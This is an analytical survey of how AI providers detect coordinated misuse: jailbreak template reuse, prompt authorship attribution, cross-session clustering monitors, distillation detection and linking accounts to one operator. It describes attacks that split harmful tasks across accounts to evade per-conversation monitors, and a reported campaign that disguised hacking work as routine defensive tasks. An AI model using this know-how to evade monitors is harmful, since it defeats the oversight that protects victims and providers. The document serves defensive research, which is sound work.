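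More recent measurements show a larger audience but don't update the estimates of template lifetimes. Shen and colleagues put the membership of Reddit's ChatGPT jailbreak forum at about 13,000, while *Dark LLMs* (2025) puts it at about 141,000. In *PrompTrend* (2025), Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues collected 198 jailbreaks and similar weaknesses from online communities between January and May 2025. They analysed these as a snapshot, so their figures can't show how long a template stays in use. Piet and colleagues followed jailbreaks over time, but their data end in December 2023.

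A template can also work on models from different providers. Angell and colleagues tested 20 open models and found that a strong jailbreak for one model was more likely to work on another if the two represented text in similar ways. Gasmi and colleagues found only limited transfer among nine commercial models. When a template does transfer, two providers may find the same text in their records even if they have no customers in common.

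### What a match proves

A close match between two long prompts is good evidence that they have a common source, because people don't independently write the same 500 words. It is much weaker evidence that the same operator sent both, and it gets weaker the more unrelated people could have obtained the text.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of accounts that attempt jailbreaks use a certain public template. If one account uses it, a second account run by the same operator has a 90% chance of using it too, while an unrelated account has a 5% chance. A match is then 18 times as likely if the accounts share an operator. But if only one in 10,000 pairs of jailbreaking accounts shares an operator, a match raises the probability that a pair does to only about 0.2%.

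Now suppose that the template has never appeared in public and only one unrelated account in 10,000 would have it. A match is then 9,000 times as likely if the accounts are under common control as if they are unrelated, and the probability of common control rises to about 47%. That is worth investigating, but common control is still slightly less likely than not, and the probability would be lower if someone were selling the template privately.

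Investigators therefore need to search forums and prompt collections for a template before they draw conclusions from a match. The date of the first public post also helps, because accounts that used the template earlier may be closer to its author. Their users may also just belong to a private Discord server where the template was shared. Small errors can be better evidence of a link than the template itself. If several accounts reproduce a spelling mistake that no public copy contains, they probably got the text from the same later copy, though many people might have read that copy. Showing that the accounts have a common operator requires evidence from outside the text, such as payments or devices.

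### What writing style adds

Researchers have long used people's habits of vocabulary, spelling and phrasing to identify who wrote books and blog posts. Prompts are much shorter. *PromptPrint* (Patel, Narayan and Patel, 2026) tested whether they still contain enough of these habits to identify the writer, using 20 WildChat prompts from each of 1,034 users. Half of the prompts were under about 100 characters.

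The best method picked the right author for 64% of prompts, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. Matching prompts by word choice worked better than matching them by meaning. A simple count of words and word pairs scored 63%, while embeddings scored 52%. When a language model paraphrased the prompts, the best method's score fell to 43%.

However, this test assumed that the author was one of the known users. An investigator usually has to determine whether the author is known at all, and the word-count method did this poorly. With the threshold set to accept 1% of prompts from unknown users, it accepted only 17% of genuine matches.

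Even the 64% may partly reflect repeated templates. Patel and colleagues filtered prompts by language, length and type of content, but list no step for removing near-duplicates. A user who sent the same template twenty times would be easy to identify regardless of writing style. The user identities are also approximate, because WildChat records hashed IP addresses instead of accounts. Patel and colleagues argue that this makes their results conservative. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's chatbot use changes, treats user-level results from WildChat with caution because the identities are approximate.

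Pham and colleagues removed near-duplicates and worked with whole conversations. They set their threshold so that no more than 10% of unknown users would be wrongly matched to a known one. At that threshold, they correctly linked at least one conversation for about 10% of the known WildChat users. For people using AI coding agents, the figure was 50–75%, though that test had only about 30 known users. A provider could hardly act on matches with such a high error rate, because up to 100 of every 1,000 innocent new users would be wrongly matched to a known one.

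They also tried grouping anonymous conversations by author without any known examples. For each conversation, their score combines the share of its group that is by the same person with the share of that person's conversations that the group contains. Their methods scored between 0.4 and 0.6 out of 1, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for crude baselines.

Rewriting the text hardly reduced the number of users Pham and colleagues could link. This seems to contradict the paraphrasing result in *PromptPrint*, but the two studies measured different things. Pham and colleagues counted a user as linked if any one conversation identified them, and their embeddings captured subject matter as well as style. A programmer who works on the same unusual project every day may be recognisable by topic even after the text is rewritten.

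Other work also suggests that what people write about can matter as much as their style. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, used language models to match pseudonymous online profiles. They found up to 68% of the true matches, with 90% of their proposed matches correct. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) gave an AI agent ChatGPT conversations with the identifying details masked. The agent correctly named one person by combining hints about location, job, research topic and career dates. The conversations came from a group of at most 12 people, so the researchers could check the answer, but one success doesn't give a success rate.

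*Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) found that language models prompted to imitate a particular author did not fool established authorship tests. This suggests that it is hard to frame another user just by prompting a model to copy their style. The finding doesn't help when software or another model wrote a campaign's prompts, because the text may then contain none of the operator's own writing habits.

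In a jailbreak campaign, investigators would have to remove the template before comparing styles, because its wording reflects the style of whoever wrote it. This would often leave little text to compare. In *PromptPrint*, the word-count method identified the user behind 39% of prompts when it had five examples from each user and 57% when it had ten. In the operation that OpenAI stopped in July 2026, users sent an average of four prompts each over the two busiest days, and those prompts included the shared pattern.

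## Clustering requests across accounts

Text matching finds accounts that send similar prompts, so it can't find a campaign in which each account sends different prompts to handle one part of a larger job. A classifier that scores one conversation at a time will also miss it, because no single conversation contains enough to look harmful.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) describes a campaign of this kind that Anthropic found in 2025. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against thirty victims. Their own software split the operation into small tasks that looked like routine defensive work, such as mapping a system or validating credentials. Anthropic recognised the operation later by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

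### Tasks split among accounts

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* proposes a monitor that follows a conversation as it develops. This works if all the pieces of an attack arrive in the same conversation, but an attacker who opens a new account starts again with an empty history. To catch that attacker, a provider needs a stateful monitor that judges a request together with earlier ones from other accounts.

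Brown and colleagues measured the gap by building a test attack. A weaker model planned how to solve hacking exercises and sent disguised pieces of the work to a stronger model, GPT-5.2, each in a new conversation. The weaker model solved none of the hardest exercises alone, but solved 37–40% of them with this help.

A standard monitor caught nearly every attack that stayed within one conversation, at a modest false positive rate, but only about 20% of those distributed across conversations. The distributed attacks could also take more than twice as many actions before the monitor detected them, and by then they had often carried out most of the break-in.

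*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, used a monitor that looked for clusters of harmful inputs across conversations, but tasks split into parts still often got past it.

### How the online monitor works

The newer monitor handles each incoming request in five steps:

1. A standard monitor, which is a language model reading only the current conversation, gives the request a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
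2. An embedding model converts the conversation so far into a list of numbers.
3. The system compares this embedding with the centre of every existing cluster. It adds the request to the nearest one, or opens a new cluster if none is near enough.
4. The cluster stores suspicious examples with their scores, removes duplicates and sorts the rest by score.
5. If the request or its cluster looks suspicious enough, a second model reads the request beside the most suspicious earlier examples and decides whether to refuse it. Otherwise the request goes ahead.

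The routing rule in step 3 measures nearness with a dot product, which multiplies the matching numbers in two lists and adds up the results. If e is the new request's embedding and c_j is the centre of cluster j, the rule assigns the request to the cluster with the largest e · c_j, as long as that value reaches a threshold τ.

In an invented example with two numbers per embedding, cluster A has its centre at (1, 0), cluster B has its centre at (0.6, 0.8), and τ is 0.9. A request at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.8 with A and 0.96 with B, so it joins B, and the system adjusts B's centre to include the new member. If the request were at (0, 1) instead, it would score 0 with A and 0.8 with B. Both scores are below 0.9, so the system would start cluster C with that request.

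A low threshold τ produces a few large clusters that mix attackers with many other people, while a high one can split a campaign across so many clusters that none looks suspicious. Brown and colleagues tuned τ on their data, along with a rule that merges two clusters when the same conversations repeatedly appear in both.

The system sends a request to the second model if the request's own score is high but not high enough for outright refusal, or if its cluster has built up enough evidence. To check the cluster, the system adds its k highest scores and also requires k earlier examples above a minimum score.

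Suppose k is 3, the sum must reach 1.5 and each score must exceed 0.4. A cluster with scores of 0.55, 0.5 and 0.5 qualifies, although none of the three would attract much attention alone. A cluster with scores of 0.95, 0.3 and 0.3 has the same total but doesn't qualify, so one alarming conversation isn't enough to send everyone else in its cluster to review.

The second model's instructions tell it to give more weight to evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one, and not to refuse a request just because it mentions vulnerabilities or security exercises. They also warn that the policy may block legitimate defensive work.

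Giving the second model a short list of suspicious examples instead of the whole log saves money and may improve its judgement. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) gave a model the complete log of many sessions. When the evidence of an attack was visible only across sessions, the model lost about half its recall, even though the log fitted comfortably in its context window. A judge that read one session at a time lost about as much. A version that kept only the 50 most suspicious fragments had the best recall in both conditions. The test had only 54 scenarios per condition and used one family of models, so it supports using a short list but doesn't establish how long the list should be.

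### Real-time and periodic clustering

A provider could instead recluster all its conversations periodically. Anthropic's Clio, which Axios described in *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024), groups conversations by topic for analysts to explore. Reclustering suits finding unfamiliar kinds of misuse, but an attack may be over before the next round.

Reclustering after every request requires too much computation to be fast enough to stop the attack. With N earlier conversations and embeddings of d numbers, comparing every pair takes work proportional to d × N². One of the streams in Brown and colleagues' experiments contained 272 harmful and 27,200 benign conversations, so each new request would require comparing about 377 million pairs.

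The online monitor compares the new request only with the M cluster centres, so the work is proportional to d × M, plus a little for sorting the results. If those 27,472 conversations formed 1,000 clusters (an invented figure), routing a new one would take 1,000 comparisons.

About 99% of requests had close to the same delay as with a standard monitor. The rest had to wait for the second model. Memory use grew in proportion to the number of clusters.

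A system that clusters requests in real time must decide using only the requests that have arrived so far. The first requests of a new campaign usually go through because there is no suspicious cluster for them to join. A weekly analysis can reassess those requests using later ones, which helps an investigation but comes too late to refuse them.

### Results in simulated traffic

Brown and colleagues hid 50 distributed attacks in traffic from coding agents and web assistants, and repeated the test five times with different benign samples. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests. The false positive rate was the share of benign conversations in which the monitor refused anything.

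| Benign conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100, looser settings | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100, looser settings | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The stateful monitor did better throughout, but at 1.47% it caught only about five more campaigns out of fifty than the standard monitor. The advantage is clearer at looser settings, where the standard monitor had to disrupt twice as many innocent conversations as the stateful one to catch 85% of campaigns.

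It also detected campaigns sooner. At the looser settings, the 99th percentile of detection time was 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of campaigns. Brown and colleagues describe this as catching attacks about 30% earlier. But they scored each missed campaign at its full length, so part of the improvement may come from missing fewer campaigns.

Performance fell as the amount of benign traffic grew, and a real service has far more benign traffic than these tests did. The earlier example of 100 harmful conversations among 10 million has about 100,000 benign conversations for each harmful one, a thousand times the ratio in the hardest test. With more benign conversations, more will resemble an attack by chance, so the monitor's advantage could shrink further.

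### The two-month test

Six testers then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor. They could see its suspicion scores and cluster assignments, and could open new sessions whenever they liked. They made more than 100,000 attacks across 2,985 sessions and 1,159 user IDs.

The testers exposed two weaknesses. Related requests sometimes landed in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, so the final version considers related clusters together. Ambiguous examples also stayed in memory too long and caused many false positives. Brown and colleagues responded by removing duplicates and ranking the stored examples, so that only the most suspicious reach the second model.

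Unexpectedly, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, in which nobody had split up a task. Testers refining a jailbreak reused variants of it under different user IDs, and these variants fell into the same clusters. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions, but within one conversation the flagging rate rose early and then levelled off.

This is encouraging for tracing jailbreak campaigns, where reuse is common. But the 1,159 IDs belonged to only six people, so related variants in this test usually came from a small group. On a public service, they might come from hundreds of strangers who copied the same public template.

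*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) found that monitors that cluster requests stop existing automated attacks that refine a jailbreak over many attempts, but don't stop attackers who adapt to the monitor.

### What a flagged cluster justifies

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day and 100 of them are harmful. At a false positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor would refuse a request in about 147,000 innocent conversations. Even if it caught all 100 harmful ones, fewer than one in 1,400 of the conversations with a refusal would be harmful.

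Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts for all reasons between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. If the 147,000 conversations came from different accounts and each led to a ban, this monitor alone would ban more than twice that daily number, and nearly all of the banned users would be innocent. A provider could choose stricter settings to flag fewer conversations, but would then miss more campaigns.

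The 1.47% is a share of conversations, but investigators review clusters. Brown and colleagues don't report what share of their flagged clusters were innocent, and the conversation rate isn't enough to calculate it. The 147,000 conversations might fall into 147 clusters of 1,000 or 14,700 clusters of ten. An analyst could review 147 clusters in a couple of weeks, but each mistake would affect 1,000 conversations. A mistake in one of the smaller clusters would affect only ten, but a small team couldn't keep up with 14,700 of them. Some refusals may also come from the first monitor alone, without any suspicious cluster.

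A cluster can correctly identify an attack and still include innocent users. If a monitor flagged a cluster of 40 accounts, of which 3 belonged to an attacker and 37 to students on a security course, a test would count this as a success because the attack was real. But a provider that banned the whole cluster would wrongly ban the 37 student accounts.

A flagged cluster can therefore justify an inquiry but not automatic bans. The analyst still has to read the examples, look for an innocent reason why they resemble one another, and find out which accounts contributed the harmful parts. Meanwhile, the monitor can keep refusing individual requests.

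### How innocent users join suspicious clusters

Embeddings group requests by topic, and people have many innocent reasons to ask about the same topic at once. Khilar (2026) calls this benign coordination in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*. Hundreds of students ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's software sends templated prompts from several accounts. A monitor can detect a campaign only if the campaign's accounts look more unusual as a group than any group of ordinary users that week.

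Khilar studied illicit distillation using WildChat conversations, treating each hashed network address as an account. The study's monitor looked for groups of accounts whose questions shifted together in an unusual direction. When 3 or 10 accounts harmlessly ran a standard set of maths questions through the model, as a customer comparing models might, they triggered an alarm in 79–80% of weeks, about as often as a distillation campaign did. The monitor detected a coordinated change of topic, whatever the reason for it.

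Ordinary behaviour also changes from month to month. Khilar used data from early weeks to set a threshold that should have produced false alarms in 1% of weeks, but it produced false alarms in 12% of later weeks. A measure of how strongly the behaviour of benign accounts was correlated roughly doubled between two periods of the same chat log. A provider that calibrates its monitor during the summer holidays might get many false alarms when universities reopen.

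In Brown and colleagues' design, other people's behaviour can change the result for an innocent user. Suppose a student asks for help with a security exercise and gets a score of 0.3, so the request goes through. An attacker then fills the same cluster with suspicious requests. When a classmate asks the same question the next day, the system sends it to the second model along with the attacker's transcripts. The second model may well allow it, but the classmate now faces a delay and some risk of refusal.

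### Keeping innocent users apart

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, tried to reduce such errors by training the embedding model specifically for this task. Their monitor is designed for a provider that has no reliable account data and must work from the text alone. An ordinary embedding places a question about old wiring far from one about flammable cables, even if both serve a plan to burn down a house for the insurance money. TwinGate's training moves the pieces of each harmful plan closer together and pushes benign requests away from them. It never pulls benign requests towards one another, because tight benign clusters could be mistaken for attacks.

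A new request passes through two models:

1. An ordinary, unmodified embedding model checks whether somebody has already asked almost the same thing. If so, the system copies its earlier decision.
2. If the request is new, the specially trained model checks whether it lies close to any earlier request. One close neighbour is enough to block it, because after this training only the pieces of a harmful plan should lie close together.

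The first check protects people who ask common questions. If 500 students paste in the same homework problem and the system allows the first copy, it will allow the other 499. But if it wrongly refuses the first copy, it will also refuse everyone who asks the same question later.

TwinGate interrupted about 77% of harmful plans while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.2% of benign requests. On average, it stepped in at piece 2.65 of a plan, after the attacker had received fewer than two answers. Requiring three close neighbours instead of one, a natural way to protect innocent users, cut recall to 51%.

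The system is also fast. Its two models are small and handled more than 1,700 requests a second on four graphics processors. Memory is the tighter limit. One processor held 6 million past requests, or 100 minutes of traffic at 1,000 requests a second, before response times rose sharply. Merging similar old requests lets the memory cover a longer period, and detection still worked well when the system kept only one entry for every four requests.

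A few months later, a team led by the same first author tested such monitors much more harshly in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They collected 91 harmful programming tasks that split into innocent-looking pieces, then generated 11,393 benign requests for exactly the same pieces in ordinary contexts. A monitor was allowed to refuse at most 1% of the benign requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated traffic.

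Within those limits, neither an adapted TwinGate nor clustering in the style of Brown and colleagues stopped any attacks in the main test. When the researchers relaxed the limit on unrelated traffic, the settings that kept TwinGate within the other limit blocked 43–63% of unrelated traffic.

These results differ from the earlier ones mainly because the studies used different benign requests. Brown and colleagues used general coding and web tasks, so few benign users would have asked for the same steps as the attackers. Sun, Zhao and colleagues made sure that many did, and proved that text alone can't reveal whose answers are later combined. How well a monitor works on a real service will therefore depend on how often innocent customers ask for the same steps as attackers. They may hardly ever ask for a rare laboratory procedure, but they constantly ask for scripts that search through folders.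 The test by Sun, Zhao and colleagues was harsher but also artificial in some ways, since it used synthetic tasks and benign requests that the researchers wrote to match them.

### Testing whole streams of traffic

A provider can also skip the clusters and ask whether a whole batch of traffic looks unusual. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, took windows of 1,500 queries, possibly from many users, and compared each with past benign traffic. Their measure, maximum mean discrepancy, combines three averages:

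(similarity within the new window) + (similarity within the old traffic) − 2 × (similarity between the two)

If the new queries come from the same mixture as the old ones, the three averages should be nearly equal and the result close to zero. Suppose instead that the new queries are unusually alike, with an average similarity of 0.6, while the old ones average 0.4 and the similarity between the two sets averages 0.35. The result is then 0.6 + 0.4 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.3. If this is higher than nearly all the values obtained by comparing benign batches with one another, the system raises an alarm.

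Liu and colleagues report false alarms on 0.3% of benign windows. They caught every attack that made up at least a quarter of the window, 93.7% of those that made up a tenth, and 59.0% of those that made up a twentieth. Even a twentieth would be a large share for a real campaign. The campaign that OpenAI stopped in July 2026 sent 16,000 prompts that fitted the pattern over its two busiest days. For those to be a twentieth of the traffic, OpenAI would have to have received just 320,000 prompts in that time.

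The false alarm rate also depends on how researchers build the test. When Khilar applied the same measure to real weekly traffic, it produced false alarms in 11.6% of weeks, although the target was 1%. Liu and colleagues drew their benign windows at random from a pool, which probably broke up the homework groups and company scripts that cause false alarms in real traffic.

Khilar's own monitor did better. In a final test on 17 weeks of data not used to design it, it caught simple distillation campaigns in 86–100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. But campaign accounts made up between 14% and 50% of all the accounts in view. When their share was 2.5% or less (50 accounts among 100,000 would be 0.05%), Khilar found no version that both kept false alarms low and caught many campaigns.

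Proxy networks may be even harder to detect, because they pass on the requests of real customers. Khilar cites an Anthropic case in which a relay sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, about six per account per day. If such traffic contains the same mix of questions as ordinary traffic, a monitor that reads only the questions cannot tell the two apart. Khilar did not simulate a relay, so the size of the problem is unknown.

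The published error rates for these monitors measure different things:

| Monitor | What it flags | What it caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | A request, sometimes because of its cluster | 65.8% of campaigns at 100 to 1 | 1.47% of benign conversations |
| TwinGate | A request close to an earlier one | About 77% of harmful plans | Under 0.2% of benign requests |
| Liu and colleagues | A window of 1,500 queries | 59.0% of windows with 5% attack traffic | 0.3% of benign windows |
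| Khilar | A group of accounts in one week | Simple campaigns in 86–100% of weeks | About 2% of weeks without a campaign |

A false alarm rate of 0.3% for windows isn't necessarily better than one of 1.47% for conversations, because each false alarm from Liu and colleagues' method covers 1,500 queries and doesn't show which of them caused it.

None of these figures comes from a provider's live monitoring across accounts. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) looks for accounts that take turns rather than accounts that send similar text. It notes that providers' own coordination detectors are not public. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* describes a planned OpenAI system that would analyze activity across interactions, in addition to the safeguards that evaluate each request individually.

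### From clusters to accounts

An investigator with several suspicious clusters can check which accounts appear in more than one. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, developed a version of this idea for fake product reviews. Their software first measures how far a batch of ratings departs from a product's normal pattern, without looking at who posted them. It subtracts the departure expected by chance, so ordinary batches average zero, and then adds the result to the total of each account that took part.

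Suppose one account took part in batches with values of 3, 2 and 4, and another in batches with values of 3, −1 and −2. Both were equally active, but the first totals 9 and the second totals 0. Fixing the values in advance stops an investigator from judging a batch suspicious because a suspect was in it, and then using the batch as evidence against the suspect.

In a test on Amazon reviews with simulated manipulators, the totals ranked a manipulator above an equally active innocent account about 74% of the time. Counting activity alone did no better than chance. An error rate of one in four is far too high for a ban. Guo and colleagues also warn that an unusual batch doesn't by itself establish coordination, intent or responsibility. The method needs accounts that return repeatedly, so it would struggle with a campaign that discards each account after four prompts.

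Clustering becomes much more useful once investigators have identified some of a campaign's accounts from other evidence. Khilar gave the monitor 30% of a campaign's accounts and had it search for others whose questions moved in the same direction. It recovered 96–100% of the campaign. A real search would do less well, because the test used ideal thresholds and assumed that the investigator knew how many accounts to look for. Investigators would also have to identify the initial 30% from records such as payments, devices and network addresses.

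## Linking accounts to one operator

Investigators use records of how people opened, paid for and used accounts, because matching prompts alone can't show that one operator controls two accounts. A detail that appears in both accounts' records becomes weaker evidence as more unrelated accounts share it.

### What two accounts can have in common

Payment details are often the best place to start because strangers rarely pay with the same card. But an employer may pay for a whole department, and two thieves may have bought the same stolen card number.

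A network address is usually weaker evidence. A home connection may serve one household, but universities, offices, mobile operators and VPNs can put thousands of people behind one address. Anthropic traced the grant-application account's logins to proxies that a banned account farm also used, but this is strong evidence of a link only if few other people used those proxies.

Websites can also record details of a visitor's device, such as the browser version, screen size, fonts and time zone. An unusual combination of these details may match only a handful of machines, although thousands of people own the same popular phone. A cookie, a small file that a site stores in the browser, is stronger evidence because it can show that the same browser opened both accounts, but that browser may be on a shared computer, such as one in a library. API traffic offers fewer of these clues because the requests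 come from developers' programs, many of which use the same code libraries.

Operators who need hundreds of accounts tend to open them in batches. The accounts may be created within the same hour, have email addresses in the same format and begin heavy use at the same time. A teacher registering a class produces a similar batch, but those accounts are unlikely to stay at maximum usage all night.

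Investigators look for combinations of signals that link accounts to one operator. In the DeepSeek campaign, Anthropic found identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, which suggested that someone was spreading one workload over many accounts.

### Timing

Researchers who study social media often look for accounts that act at the same moment. *TeleTwin* (2026) cites work by Giglietto and colleagues, who detected groups of pages that posted the same links within short time windows. When one program sends requests to an AI model through several accounts, the accounts may instead take turns, as Khilar explains in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*.

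Suppose a program has eight workers. For each request, a worker picks one of forty accounts at random, sends the request and waits for the answer before sending another. Each worker spends 80% of its time waiting. Any one account is busy only occasionally, but the total number of requests in progress averages 6.4 and never exceeds eight.

If the forty accounts belonged to unrelated users, the variance of the total would equal the sum of the accounts' variances. Here the accounts' variances add up to about 6.3, while the variance of the total is about 1.3. The ratio is 0.2 instead of 1 because whenever one account goes idle, the worker that was using it soon starts a request on another.

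Khilar tested whether patterns like this could help a provider that already knows a fifth of a campaign's accounts find the rest. Khilar inserted simulated groups of accounts into an hour of real traffic from a public AI platform with between 1,611 and 3,069 active accounts. For four ways of distributing requests, 20 minutes of data were enough to rank an account from the group above an unrelated one 94–100% of the time, but the ranking was much less accurate for some others.

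One of those four groups represented a legitimate company that spread its work over several accounts it owned. In an earlier test with simulated users, the method found the company's accounts more reliably than a campaign's. When Khilar took as many top-ranked accounts as each group contained, all of them belonged to the group in the company's case, compared with 72% in the campaign's.

Real traffic contained such groups too. In one hour, 46 accounts each completed between 183 and 191 requests, nearly all to one model. Random assignment would have produced counts from roughly 155 to 220, so a program was almost certainly assigning requests to the accounts in turn. Khilar couldn't tell who ran it, and points out that sharing accounts this way may be legitimate on an open platform. If there are ten honest groups of this kind for every campaign, ten out of eleven alarms based on timing alone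 will flag honest users.

A provider can also test a suspected link by delaying the end of randomly chosen answers to one account by a fraction of a second and checking whether the next request from another account also arrives late. The delay shouldn't affect requests from unrelated accounts. In Khilar's tests, a delay of 0.15 seconds was enough to link separate halves of several groups, including the company's. A positive result is strong evidence that the same software runs both accounts, but it doesn't show what the software is for.

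### Traffic that moves after a ban

Banning an account can also reveal its link to others, because work that stops on one account may resume on another. Operators affiliated with Alibaba reached Claude through two main pools of fraudulent accounts. After Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second.

Khilar saw a small version of this when a test service refused requests from accounts that had used up their quotas. In several groups, after one account was refused, another started a request within 0.3 seconds far more often than chance would predict. Refusals and bans both happen at an exact time, so investigators can look for a reaction after them.

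On a large service, thousands of unrelated accounts may start work on the day of a ban, so investigators also need to compare what the accounts are working on. Suppose a banned account had reached number 4,217 in a numbered set of 10,000 exercises. A new account that starts at 4,218 an hour later very likely belongs to the same operator, but one that only asks for help with similar exercises may belong to someone else.

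Moving to new accounts also leaves investigators with less account history. In the fake-review experiments by Guo and colleagues, when identities were reused least, the scores ranked a manipulator above an innocent account 50% of the time, no better than chance. This rose to about 80% as the same manipulation came from fewer, more heavily reused identities. A provider that immediately bans accounts limits the harm they can do but may have less evidence for linking them.

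### From pairs to a graph

Investigators can combine these links in a graph, where each account is a point and each shared trace is a line between two points. If account A shares a card with B, and B shares a device with C, then A and C fall into the same group even though they share no trace directly. Investigators can follow such chains from a few known accounts to hundreds of others, but a single mistaken link can also bring unrelated accounts into the group.

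Suppose a service has a million accounts, and a method wrongly links two unrelated accounts twice in every million comparisons. Each account is compared with 999,999 others, so it gets two false links on average. According to a standard result about random graphs, about 80% of the accounts would belong to one connected group. If the error rate were four times lower, each account would get half a false link on average, and the largest group would contain only a few dozen accounts. A giant group starts to form abruptly when the average passes one false link per account.

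In practice, false links cluster around things many people share, such as a university's network, rather than occurring at random. One such hub can merge thousands of unrelated accounts into one group. This happened when Khilar linked accounts whose requests tended to start just after another account's had finished. The platform's busiest accounts finished a request every few milliseconds, so other accounts' requests were constantly starting just afterwards. The resulting graph merged real customers with simulated campaigns.

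Investigators can reduce these errors by giving less weight to common traces, requiring two different kinds of evidence for a link, and checking any account that is the only connection between two large groups. One provider's graph may still cover only part of a campaign. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that US agencies allege Moonshot distilled 18 American models. If so, the relevant accounts would be spread over several companies.

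### What social networks can teach

Researchers call fake accounts controlled by one person Sybils, and have spent years looking for them in the friendship graphs of social networks. According to *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2011), four early detectors assume that an attacker can create any number of Sybils and connect them to one another, but can persuade few real users to connect with them. The Sybils should therefore form a region with only a few links to the rest of the network, and an algorithm can look for the small set of links that separates the two.

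The Sybil detectors differed in design, but *A Survey on Privacy and Security in Online Social Networks* (2015) cites a finding by Viswanath and colleagues that they all, in effect, search for the community around an already trusted account. They worked on artificial test graphs, but as of 2011 nobody had shown that they could find Sybils on a live network.

Real social networks often didn't fit these assumptions. *SybilFuse* (2018) notes that connections on the Chinese network Renren did not reflect strong trust, and that some honest Twitter users automatically followed anyone who followed them. Such users give fake accounts many links to honest ones, so there may be no small set of links that separates the two groups.

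An AI provider is also at a disadvantage because its customers don't befriend one another, so it has to build its graph largely from details that the operator chooses. *More Efficient Sybil Detection Mechanisms Leveraging Resistance of Users to Attack Requests* (2025) explains that Sybils control details such as their usernames, pictures and network addresses, but have very little control over their position in a social network, because that depends on how other people respond to them.

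Methods based on behaviour should transfer better. A framework by Pacheco and colleagues, which *TeleTwin* also summarises, links accounts whose behaviour is unexpectedly similar. To use it, an AI provider would first need to measure how similar ordinary customers are. For example, two accounts both being busy at nine on a Monday morning is weak evidence of a link, because most office workers are busy then.

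### Putting numbers on the evidence

A likelihood ratio measures how far a shared trace should change an investigator's opinion. It is the chance of seeing the trace if one operator controls both accounts, divided by the chance of seeing it if a different person controls each. The investigator multiplies the prior odds that one operator controls both accounts by this ratio to get the updated odds.

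In this invented example, one in every 100,000 pairs of accounts has a common operator. Investigators find two accounts that share a rare private template, a payment trace and a timing pattern.

| Shared trace | Pairs with one operator | Pairs with different operators | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private template | 50% | 0.1% | 500 |
| Payment trace | 20% | 0.01% | 2,000 |
| Timing | 60% | 3% | 20 |

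The three ratios multiply to 20 million. Starting odds of 1 to 100,000 therefore become 200 to 1 in favour of a common operator, or a probability of 99.5%.

If the template turns out to be public, and 25% of pairs with different operators share it, its ratio falls from 500 to 2. The final odds then fall to 0.8 to 1, a probability of about 44%. An investigator who had missed the forum post would still be almost certain of the link.

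Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the traces are independent. Among accounts with different operators, those that share a payment trace must be no more likely than others to share a template or timing. This assumption can be badly wrong when a reseller pays for its customers' accounts, gives them all the same template and sends their requests through the same software.

Suppose that 100 of 10 million account pairs have a common operator. Of those 100, 6% (50% × 20% × 60%), or six pairs, match on all three traces. Only 0.03 full matches would be expected among the unrelated pairs, so the odds that a full match has a common operator are again 200 to 1. Now suppose that 500 of the 10 million pairs are strangers who bought access from the same reseller, and that they match on all three traces as often as pairs with a common operator. They add 30 full matches, and the odds fall to about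 1 to 5.

Those 500 pairs are one in 20,000 of the total, too few to change the percentages in the table much. An investigator could measure each trace correctly and still arrive at 200 to 1. Investigators can avoid this error by treating the reseller as a separate explanation and looking for evidence that a reseller would not produce, such as two accounts continuing the same unfinished piece of work.

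### Proxy networks and account pools

Resellers of this kind are common. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) calls them shadow APIs and investigates whether they supply the models they advertise. In a proxy network, the reseller controls the accounts while its customers decide what to ask. Investigators who correctly link thousands of accounts to one operator may therefore still be wrong about who wrote the requests. The underlying limit, described in *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), is that a provider can log each request and its account but can't see what happened to the request before it arrived.

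One network described in Anthropic's February 2026 report managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Linking those accounts would identify the network but would do little to show which requests came from the distillers, so treating every customer as part of the campaign would be a serious mistake.

According to Anthropic, some of the accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. If an investigator assigned each account to a single laboratory, some of DeepSeek's requests would count as Alibaba's. To measure each campaign, investigators have to attribute individual requests to laboratories.

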